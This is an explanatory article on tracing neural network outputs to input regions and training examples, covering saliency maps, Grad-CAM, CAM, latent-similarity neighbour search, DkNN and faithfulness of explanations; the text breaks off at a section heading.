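# Tracing a neural network's output to input regions and training examples with hidden layers and gradients

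## Two kinds of attribution, to parts of the input and to training examples

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a model's output back to the things that contributed to it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input such as pixels or words, from data attribution (also called training-example attribution), which scores the examples in the training set. "Attribution" can also mean something closer to citation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates contributive attribution, which finds the training data behind an output, from corroborative attribution, which finds documents that support the output, whether or not the model learned it from them.

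Some methods of both kinds use the internals of a neural network. In 2017, Raaijmakers, Sappelli and Kraaij compared hidden layers to look for similar training examples. *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, used gradients to mark the image regions that contributed to an output.

### From pixels to a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used an image classifier typical of the period when these methods appeared. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, contains 150,528 numbers.

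The numbers then pass through a series of hidden layers between the input and the output. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks of this sort replaces a negative result with zero. The number it outputs is its activation. The weights and constants, which are the network's parameters, are the same for every photograph, while the activations vary.

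The first five layers of Simonyan and colleagues' network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and produces one activation at each position. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. If a filter responds to vertical edges, its feature map has high values wherever the image has vertical edges. Later convolutional layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the layer before, so they can respond to larger things such as an ear or a wheel. Their feature maps are coarser than the image but keep its layout, so the top left of the map corresponds to the top left of the image.

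Fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers, and each of their units receives every activation from the layer before. In this network, such a layer has 4,096 units, so its activations for a photograph are the coordinates of a point in the layer's 4,096-dimensional latent space. Two photographs have high latent similarity when their points are close together, which can happen even when their pixels differ greatly.

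The last layer outputs a class score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a network with three classes gives a photograph a score of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probability of cat is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e⁰), or about 0.88. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. If the dog score drops from 3 to 0, the probability of cat rises to about 0.99, although the cat score is still 5.

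The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. In the three-class example, it is 0.13 if the label is cat and 2.13 if the label is dog. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the training set. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network classifies new photographs without using the training photographs again. A training photograph therefore affects the output only through the parameters, which makes tracing an output to training examples harder than tracing it to pixels.

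### Three gradients

A gradient is the set of rates at which one quantity changes as others change. Software computes it in one backward pass through the layers, starting from the output. Papers on attribution use the word for three sets of rates, often without specifying which.

| Gradient | One entry for each | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Class score with respect to pixels | colour value in the input image | saliency maps |
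| Class score with respect to activations | activation in a chosen hidden layer | Grad-CAM |
| Loss with respect to parameters | weight or constant in the network | gradient similarity, influence functions, and training itself |

The oldest of these methods in image attribution uses the gradient of the class score with respect to pixels. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score near a given photograph by a linear function of its pixels, with the gradient as the coefficients. A small change to a pixel with a large coefficient would alter the score most. They took the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel and drew the result as a heatmap, which shows how much each part of the input is said to have contributed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy. Grad-CAM instead takes the gradient of the class score with respect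 to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Its heatmap is coarser but separates one class from another better.

Both of these gradients hold the parameters fixed, whereas the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters holds the photograph fixed and describes how the loss on it would change if the parameters moved. This gradient has one entry per parameter, and every training example has its own. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes several methods that compare the gradient for a new input with the gradient for each training example. Since a new input has no label, they use the class that the network predicted. Gradient similarity measures how closely the two gradients point the same way. When they do, a small training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. Influence functions, which Koh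 and Liang adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), also correct for the effect of the rest of the training set. Latent similarity uses only activations, not gradients.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen if part of the input or a training example were removed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient with respect to the input predicts the effect of removing part of it well only if the model is close to linear between the original input and the input without that part, and that ordinary training gives no reason to expect this. Influence functions have the same problem with training examples, because they start from an infinitesimal change in the weight of one example.

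### Three meanings of "this supports the output"

People may say that a region of the input or a training example supported a network's output. For a region, they may mean that the network used it. For a training example, they may mean that the network represents it much as it represents the input, or that the output would have been different without it. These three meanings can lead to very different attributions, as an invented case shows.

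A network gives a photograph of a cat a high score for "cat". The photograph has a picture agency's watermark in one corner. The training set contains 300 cat photographs from the same agency, all with the watermark, and no watermarked pictures of anything else. One of the 300 is a near-duplicate of the new photograph, taken a second earlier.

If covering the watermark makes the cat score collapse, while covering the cat hardly lowers it, the network used the watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported similar behaviour in a real classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard dataset carried a source tag. A Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, no longer recognised a horse once they cut the tag away, and it changed its answer from car to horse when they pasted the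 tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. A deep neural network that they tuned on the same photographs responded to the horse and rider, so a flaw in the data does not determine what a given model will use.

Neural networks can also respond to watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some with Chinese watermarks. They added random strings of characters to 998 photographs and ran them through the networks. Nearly all the networks had class scores that reliably separated pictures with Chinese characters from pictures without them. In GoogLeNet, the scores for up to 285 of the 1,000 classes did so.

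Grad-CAM tries to identify only which region of the input the network used. It takes a trained network, one image and one class, and does not use the training set. In the invented case, it could at best highlight the watermark, but it could not find the 300 photographs from which the network learned to respond to it.

A search by latent similarity would very likely return the near-duplicate, since almost everything about the two pictures matches, but it would not show which shared features made them similar. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, broke such similarities down into pairs of image regions. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks depended on a written logo in the lower left corner, while in two other networks it depended on the truck. Madsen and colleagues,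 who retrieve training text for a language model by latent similarity, explicitly do not claim that the retrieved text caused the output.

The claim about influence is causal. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan K and Søgaard, 2021) gives the standard leave-one-out definition: an example's influence is the model's loss on the new input when trained without the example, minus its loss when trained with it, keeping everything else the same. A positive result means that the example helped. In the invented case, the near-duplicate would score close to zero, because the other 299 watermarked cat images would teach the network the same thing. If all 300 were removed, the network would have to learn to recognize cats by the animals' appearance instead of the watermark.

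Karthikeyan K and Søgaard describe a toy classifier in which two training points sit side by side. Removing either one barely moves the boundary between the classes, but removing both moves it completely, so they conclude that calling such points uninfluential is misleading. They also show that when a test input is an exact copy of a training example, another example may still have more influence on the output. Finding a near-duplicate in the training set is therefore poor evidence that the output depended on it.

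Even when a single training example matters, its effect is hard to detect. Two training runs on identical data can give different predictions, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed to measure one example's influence grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment on a small network in which a very large number of runs revealed a real but tiny shift in the average output when one example was removed.

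### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed or learned from, and plausible if it convinces a person. In the invented example, a heatmap over the cat's face would be plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap over the watermark would be faithful, though many viewers would think the method was faulty. The near-duplicate is plausible whether it is meant to show latent similarity or influence, but it is faithful only as an explanation of similarity.

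Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility to people. They describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. The judge cannot tell that the account is false by reading it, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to the computation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested image models on data with a planted shortcut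 and also found that an explanation's fidelity to the model could not be inferred from its plausibility.

Faithfulness is also harder to measure than its definition suggests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures come from work on text. Sufficiency measures whether the selected part of the input is enough to keep the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing that part weakens the prediction.

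A network might give a cat probability of 0.90 to a cat photograph with the watermark in two corners. One watermark alone might give 0.85, but deleting it would leave 0.88 because the other is still there. The cat's face alone might give 0.50, and deleting it would leave 0.80. The watermark therefore scores better on sufficiency, and the face scores better on comprehensiveness. As with the 300 cat photographs, removing one of two things that have the same effect shows very little. Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure needs to be justified for each use, and Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

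### Why these methods need the network's internals

Some attribution methods work without examining the network's internals. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a grey square and records how far the class score falls, so it needs only the network's outputs. Leave-one-out retraining does not use the internals either, but it requires the training set and the means to train again.

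The main objection to both is the amount of computation they require. Zhang and colleagues note that perturbing an input takes at least one run of the model for each feature, while a gradient takes only one or a few passes. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, testing every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs. Testing every training example separately for Simonyan and colleagues' network would require training it another 1.2 million times. Koh and Liang avoid the retraining by using gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters and products involving the loss's second derivatives. Computing these requires access to the parameters.

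Latent similarity is closeness between activations in a hidden layer, so measuring it requires access to those activations, which cannot be read from the outputs. Someone who can only send pictures to a commercial classifier and read its answers can try occlusion, but cannot compute a Grad-CAM heatmap or compare latent representations. To attribute an output to training examples, they would also need the training data, which many developers keep private.

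## Finding similar training examples in a network's hidden layers

Explaining a model's prediction with similar past cases predates deep learning. In the 1999 medical informatics symposium paper *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues proposed showing the training cases most similar to the new one, using the trained model to measure similarity.

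Raw records are a poor basis for measuring similarity. If every entry counts equally, two patients who match in height, weight and postcode would seem alike even if their blood pressure differed greatly. Training a network to predict heart disease makes it respond more to some differences than to others, so comparing its activations gives a measure of similarity suited to the task. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, credit Caruana and colleagues with pioneering the comparison of activations in networks with a single hidden layer.

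Raaijmakers, Sappelli and Kraaij (2017), in *Investigating the interpretability of hidden layers in deep text mining*, extended this method to a deeper network that classifies text. They asked whether people could interpret a hidden layer by reading the training texts that produce similar activations, and how those texts change from layer to layer.

### The search in a text classifier

Once the network is trained, the search runs every training text through it and stores the activations of one hidden layer alongside the text. For a new text, it computes the activations in the same layer, finds the nearest stored vector and returns the training text that produced it. Raaijmakers and colleagues repeated this for each of five hidden layers, so every new text had five nearest neighbours, some of which could be the same training text.

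Their network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every layer is fully connected. Raaijmakers and colleagues represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers using word2vec, which learns from the contexts in which words occur and gives words with similar contexts similar vectors. The network's input was the sum of the vectors of all the words in a text. This discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input. They trained the network separately on six two-class datasets, using 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing, and did not tune its design to any dataset.

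To measure how similar each neighbour was to the new text, they used Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) introduced in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*. It treats a text as a set of words whose weights add up to 1, and compares two texts by moving all the weight from the words of the first to the words of the second. Each move between two words counts as the weight moved times the distance between their word2vec vectors, and the Word Mover's Distance is the smallest possible total.

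Let dᵢ be the weight of word i in one text, d′ⱼ the weight of word j in the other, and c(i, j) the distance between their vectors. The calculation finds non-negative amounts Tᵢⱼ that minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(i, j). The amounts leaving word i must add up to dᵢ, and the amounts arriving at word j must add up to d′ⱼ.

Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois". Without function words such as "the" and "in", each sentence has four words, each with a weight of 0.25. Moving the weight from "Obama" to "President", "speaks" to "greets", "media" to "press" and "Illinois" to "Chicago" gives the smallest total distance, 1.07. A sentence about a band giving a concert in Japan is farther from the one about the President, at 1.63. A count of shared words could not show which of the two is closer, since neither shares a content word with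 the sentence about the President.

### Distance from layer to layer

For each pair of consecutive layers, Raaijmakers and colleagues compared how far each layer's neighbours were from the new texts. They used a one-tailed Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the distances together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A negative z means that the later layer's neighbours were further away, and a z below about −1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

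| Dataset | Texts | Layers 1 to 2 | Layers 2 to 3 | Layers 3 to 4 | Layers 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol (film reviews, positive or negative) | 10,662 | −9.28 | −6.98 | −4.30 | −2.65 |
| Subj (film reviews, subjective or objective) | 10,000 | −7.12 | −5.27 | −4.50 | −1.78 |
| Intent (emails, with or without an intent) | 3,656 | −3.90 | −2.06 | −2.62 | −2.30 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews, positive or negative) | 1,000 | −2.82 | −2.33 | −1.89 | −0.63 |
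| Amazon (product reviews, positive or negative) | 1,000 | −0.70 | −2.00 | −2.13 | −0.99 |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 1,000 | −1.19 | −1.86 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The distance rose significantly at every step in Pol, Subj and Intent, at three steps in Yelp, at two in Amazon and at one in IMDB. Raaijmakers and colleagues call a significant rise "semantic drift", in which the neighbours become more remote in meaning. Where they found no significant rise, they concluded that the same training text remains a neighbour from one layer to the next. They suggest that engineers could use this persistence as a sign that the training data closely fit the test data.

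The test cannot support the conclusion about persistence. All six non-significant results come from the three datasets with 1,000 texts, whose test sets have only about 200 texts, compared with about 2,000 in Pol and Subj. For a shift of a given size, z grows with the square root of the number of texts. With ten times as many Amazon reviews, the same shift between layers 1 and 2 would have given a z of about −2.2 instead of −0.70. By this calculation, four of the six results would have been significant with ten times as many texts. Only the last two steps in IMDB look close to no change.

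Even if the distances truly did not change between layers, this would not show that the neighbours stayed the same, because every test text could get a new neighbour while the overall spread of distances remained as before. Counting how many test texts keep the same neighbour from one layer to the next would measure this directly. The rank-sum test also treats the two sets of distances as independent, although every test text contributes one distance to each. A test for paired data would be better at detecting small changes.

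The rise in distance is better established, but it may be weak evidence about meaning. The network's input is a sum of word2vec vectors, and Word Mover's Distance uses the same vectors. Kusner and colleagues prove that the Word Mover's Distance between two texts is never smaller than the distance between their average word vectors. Layer 1 is one step from the summed vectors, so its neighbours probably have similar sums, which makes a low Word Mover's Distance possible. Later layers help separate two classes, and they can bring together a complaint about a battery and a complaint about a headset that share almost no words. One could therefore expect a classifier with this input to show rising distances.

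In *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021) repeated Kusner and colleagues' experiments and found that most of the measure's advantage over simple word counts disappeared once they adjusted the counts for text length. With 300-dimensional word vectors, the distances also resembled those from word counts. Some of the semantic drift may therefore just be a fall in the number of shared words.

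### The disappointed customer

Raaijmakers and colleagues illustrate how nearest neighbours change between layers with an Amazon review that reads "I'm very disappointed with my decision." In layer 1, its nearest neighbour is "I am very pleased with my purchase." In layer 2, it is another positive review, and in layers 3, 4 and 5, it is "very disappointed."

The neighbours in the first two layers have the opposite sentiment, which may be because word2vec gives "disappointed" and "pleased" similar vectors. Word2vec learns from contexts, and Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, note that antonyms often occur in similar contexts because one can replace the other in a sentence. *Solving Verbal Comprehension Questions in IQ Test by Knowledge-Powered Word Embedding* (2015) includes a solver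 that looks for a word's antonym among the words closest to it. The two reviews are otherwise much alike, so the network has to learn the difference in sentiment from the labels. Here, that difference first affects the nearest neighbour in layer 3.

Raaijmakers and colleagues describe the early neighbours as a derailment from which the network recovers. But these neighbours don't necessarily indicate an error, since layer 1 does not have to separate the classes by itself. Looking at a single layer can still be misleading. Someone who saw only the neighbour from layer 1 might conclude that the network had mistaken a complaint for praise, even though its behaviour looks entirely sensible at layer 5.

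Raaijmakers and colleagues chose one of the five candidate neighbours to show to users, the one with the smallest Word Mover's Distance from the new text. Some pairs match closely. For example, a review of a product that broke after two days of use is paired with one that begins "I purchased this and within 2 days it was no longer working!" But in the Yelp examples, a complaint about a burger ordered rare and served well done is paired with "Damn good steak".

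This rule selects for plausibility, because it picks the text most similar to the input from any layer, and Word Mover's Distance measures that similarity independently of the network. Searching the whole training set by the same distance would always find a text at least as close, without using the network. The published examples also include only pairs with a distance below 1.0. Raaijmakers and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal and in need of human evaluation.

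### Choosing a layer, a distance and a number of neighbours

The choice of layer can completely change which training examples a search returns. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, retrieved neighbours from each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a common image classifier. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first layers returned pictures with similar colours and textures, many of them showing different objects. Middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked little like the original car.

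Dong and colleagues also classified each test image by a vote among its neighbours and measured the accuracy. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours. Middle layers gave the best results for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, votes from layers 16 and 19 were about as accurate as the network itself, but votes from layer 15 were much less accurate. Choosing the layer with the most accurate vote tends to select one that groups images by class, but another layer's neighbours may resemble the input more closely in detail.

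The distance measure also affects which training examples count as most similar. Suppose a layer has three units, and their activations are (2, 1, 0) for a new input, (4, 2, 0) for training example A and (2, 0, 0) for training example B. By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, B is nearer, at 1 against 2.24 for A. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors, so A is more similar, with the maximum score of 1 against 0.89 for B. Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity, as do Dong and colleagues. Raaijmakers and colleagues do not specify which distance they used in latent space.

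*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) compares two inputs only by which hidden units they activate. Their similarity is the share of units that are active for both or inactive for both. In the three-unit example, A agrees with the new input on all three units and B on two. The paper uses this measure because, in a network whose units replace negative results with zero, inputs that activate the same units go through the same linear calculation.

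All these measures count a unit even if the rest of the network makes little use of it. A unit that responds strongly to the sky in two photographs can make them similar even if it hardly affects the score for the predicted class. *NObSP* (2026) instead gives each example a vector of contributions to the predicted class and compares these vectors by cosine similarity. Its neighbours are meant to be training examples whose predictions the network forms in a similar way. Several studies have compared these measures experimentally.

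How many neighbours to retrieve depends partly on their purpose. A single neighbour is easy to examine, but it may be atypical or mislabelled. A larger group shows more of how a region of latent space is populated, although duplicates can fill the group. Sato and colleagues found many duplicates in the standard text datasets they examined, including 976 duplicate pairs among 3,108 tweets, and noted that duplicates give their class unjustified extra weight in a vote.

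The nearest examples are also not always the best ones to show. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) report that presenting the nearest case has shortcomings, and argue for selecting cases by how useful they are as explanations. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares an ordinary nearest-neighbour search with a method that looks for neighbours typical of the predicted class. The ordinary search found images at an average distance of 4.92 from the test image and 5.55 from the class prototype, a point representing the whole class. The other method's images were further from the test image, at 6.87, but closer to the prototype, at 4.14, so they illustrate the class better but the particular input less well.

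### Letting the neighbours decide

In Raaijmakers and colleagues' method, the network doesn't use the neighbours to make its prediction, so they could all be irrelevant to that prediction. Several later methods avoid this problem by using the neighbours to predict. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) keeps the trained network but replaces its final answer with a vote. For every layer, it finds the k training examples whose activations are closest to those of the new input (k was 75 in the experiments) and collects their labels.

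DkNN then counts, for each possible class, how many of the collected labels differ from it. This count is the class's nonconformity. To judge whether it is high, DkNN compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. The count for each calibration example is the number of neighbours whose labels differ from its correct label. A class's score is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as the count for that class. DkNN predicts the class with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest score is its confidence.

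For example, DkNN might find the 75 training examples nearest to an image of a handwritten digit in each of a network's four layers. Of these 300 neighbours, 270 have the label 7, 20 have the label 1, and 10 have other labels. A label's nonconformity is the number of neighbours with a different label, so it is 30 for 7 and 280 for 1. If 600 of the 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 30 or more, 7 gets a score of 600/750, or 0.8. If only 3 have a nonconformity of 280 or more, 1 gets a score of 0.004. DkNN then predicts 7 with a credibility of 0.8, the highest score, and a confidence of 0.996, which is 1 minus the second-highest score.

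Credibility is useful when the training set contains nothing relevant. Papernot and McDaniel gave their digit classifier pictures of letters, for which every possible answer is wrong. The network gave its chosen class an average probability of 33%, while DkNN's average credibility was 6%. They also searched the test sets for images whose official label differed from a high-credibility DkNN prediction, and found several clearly mislabelled digits.

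Attackers can target latent similarity. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network err. On digits altered by one common attack, the ordinary network was right 0.7% of the time, while DkNN was right 94.4% of the time because the altered images still had neighbours from their original class in the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel then targeted the neighbours by changing an image until its first-layer activations resembled those of an image from another class. This attack succeeded against DkNN on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and, with different settings, on 70% of a set of house numbers. Many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

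To show how neighbours can explain a mistake, Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet classifier had labelled "basketball". They retrieved the ten nearest training images by the activations of the last hidden layer. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air that looked like the football in the photograph. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket". The neighbours were now white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on green lawns. The researchers suggest that the ball contributed to the first prediction, perhaps along with skin colour.

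The neighbours are weak evidence for this. Papernot and McDaniel took them only from the predicted class, so they had to be basketball pictures in the first case and racket pictures in the second. They could not show whether the photograph was also close to pictures of American football. The cropping is better evidence because it tests how the output changes without the ball, although it also removed some of the surrounding picture.

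In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied DkNN to text and combined attribution to training examples with attribution to input words. They define a prediction's conformity as the percentage of the input's training neighbours that belong to the predicted class. They score each word's importance by how far conformity falls when the word is deleted.

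Wallace and colleagues compared the conformity method with two methods that use the network's ordinary probability: deleting a word and measuring how far the probability falls, and estimating that fall with a gradient. On film reviews averaging about 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.65 words, against 5.79 for deletion with ordinary probabilities and 5.32 for the gradient. It was also less likely to treat "terribly" as negative in phrases such as "terribly charismatic". They judged these results mainly by whether the highlighted words matched human ideas of sentiment, which tests plausibility. They also found that the conformity method sometimes highlights nothing. If a review expresses its opinion in four different ways, deleting one of them leaves its neighbours unchanged, just as deleting one of two watermarks barely changes a cat score.

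### What the vote costs

DkNN has to store the activations of every layer for every training example. With 60,000 training images, 20,000 activations per image and four bytes per activation, a single layer takes 4.8 gigabytes. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) uses only the last hidden layer. It fine-tunes a language model to classify text, averages that layer's activations over all the words, and gives the resulting vectors to a simpler classifier whose decisions can be traced to particular training examples.

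They tried three such classifiers, which they call wrapper boxes. The first is an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote. The second is a decision tree, which sorts training examples into groups by yes-or-no tests on the activations and predicts the majority label of the group the new input lands in. The third, L-means, divides the training set into as many clusters as there are classes and gives each input the label of the nearest cluster centre.

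The table compares the accuracy of the original networks with that of the nearest-neighbour votes. The first six rows are selected from the DkNN results of Papernot and McDaniel and of Wallace and colleagues, and the last six come from *Wrapper Boxes*. SNLI and e-SNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task and network | Network alone | Neighbours' vote |
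|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| House numbers, convolutional network | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Film-review sentiment, LSTM | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Question topics, convolutional network | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| SNLI, LSTM | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Toxic statements, BART | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Toxic statements, DeBERTa | 82.8% | 83.7% |
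| Toxic statements, Flan-T5 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 90.2% |

None of these changes reaches a full percentage point. The other wrapper boxes sometimes reduced performance more. With BART on e-SNLI, L-means lost 2.8 points of accuracy. With DeBERTa on toxic statements, the decision tree lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but its recall, the share of toxic statements that it caught, fell by almost 12 points. The drop in recall had little effect on accuracy because about three quarters of the statements were harmless.

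A nearest-neighbour vote can be as accurate as the network and still make different predictions. On e-SNLI, BART is wrong on 9.7% of the pairs and its nearest-neighbour vote on 9.6%. If they made their mistakes on different pairs, they would disagree on more than 19% of the test set. Su and colleagues state that the retrieved examples faithfully explain the wrapper box, which makes its own prediction, but not the original network.

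L-means replaces more than half a million training pairs in e-SNLI with three cluster centres and still comes within three points of every network. This suggests that the nearest-neighbour vote loses so little accuracy because the networks have separated the classes by the last hidden layer, so well that many rules for drawing the boundary give similar answers. The vote's high accuracy therefore does not show that the original network works like a nearest-neighbour search.

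With k at 75 and four layers, DkNN bases its prediction on the votes of 300 training examples, far more than anyone will read. Su and colleagues point out that showing only some of them makes the explanation simpler but less faithful to the vote, while letting fewer examples vote may reduce accuracy. A small selection can also have a different majority label from the full group. When that happens, they suggest showing the nearest neighbours whose majority matches the prediction, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

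Wrapper boxes can also identify training examples whose removal would change a decision, which could help someone contest the decision by pointing to the data responsible. For the nearest-neighbour vote, Su and colleagues found such a set for every test input and confirmed that removing it changed the prediction. The median set contained 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for e-SNLI. An earlier method, which uses influence functions and a linear classifier, found such sets for 27% of the toxic statements and fewer than 1% of the e-SNLI pairs.

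Perfect success is unsurprising, because deleting enough neighbours with the winning label must eventually make another label win. Su and colleagues also removed the examples only from the vote. They did not retrain the language model that produces the activations, which had already been trained on those examples. Their result therefore measures the examples' effect on the vote but leaves out their effect on the latent space in which the vote takes place, which is also part of their influence on the whole system.

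A more thorough solution is to build the comparison with training examples into the network from the start. *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* develops such a model, NN-kNN, which learns its features, its distance measure and the weight of each training case together. The neighbours produce the model's only prediction, so there is no second network to explain. The first version of NN-kNN had too many parameters, scaled badly and relied on surface features, and the newer version aims to correct these faults. NN-kNN does not explain a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

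## How Grad-CAM marks the image regions behind a class score

Like a search by latent similarity, Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses a network's activations, but to find regions of the input image rather than training examples. It extends Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

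### Class Activation Mapping

CAM works only in networks whose last convolutional layer is followed by global average pooling and a single linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its activations. To compute a class score, the linear layer multiplies each average by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products. A linear layer can also add a constant to each score, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

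Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation in row i and column j of feature map k, Z the number of positions in the map, and wₖ the weight of map k for the chosen class. The class score y is then:

y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Weighting the maps first and averaging afterwards would give the same score. CAM therefore leaves out the averaging and uses the weighted sum at each position as its heatmap:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

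The average of M over all positions equals the class score, so the heatmap M divides the score exactly among the positions. The last step enlarges M to the size of the image. For a photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" on the flat lower part. In a network that classified actions, the heatmap for "brushing teeth" marked the toothbrush.

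Many image classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so CAM could not explain them as they were. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers from VGGnet, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The network's top class was then wrong for 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. The heatmaps also describe the altered network, which may use different parts of an image from the original.

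### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to produce heatmaps without altering the network. When fully connected layers lie between the feature maps and the class score, no single weight connects a map to a class, so Grad-CAM calculates one from gradients.

The network first processes the image as usual. A backward pass from the score of the chosen class to the last convolutional layer then gives ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation. Averaging these gradients over all positions in map k gives the map's weight:

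αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM multiplies every map by its weight, adds the maps together, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In VGG-16, the version of VGGnet that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, L is a 14 by 14 grid of values. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values smoothly, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The software scales the values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them.

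Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because its maps respond to whole objects and their parts while still keeping the layout of the image. Heatmaps got worse the earlier the layer. In a 200-layer ResNet, heatmaps from the last group of layers correctly marked a cat and a dog, but those from earlier groups, which have finer grids, did not.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, so every location in the map gets the same weight. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this introduces an error whenever the gradient varies across the map.

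### Where Grad-CAM and CAM agree

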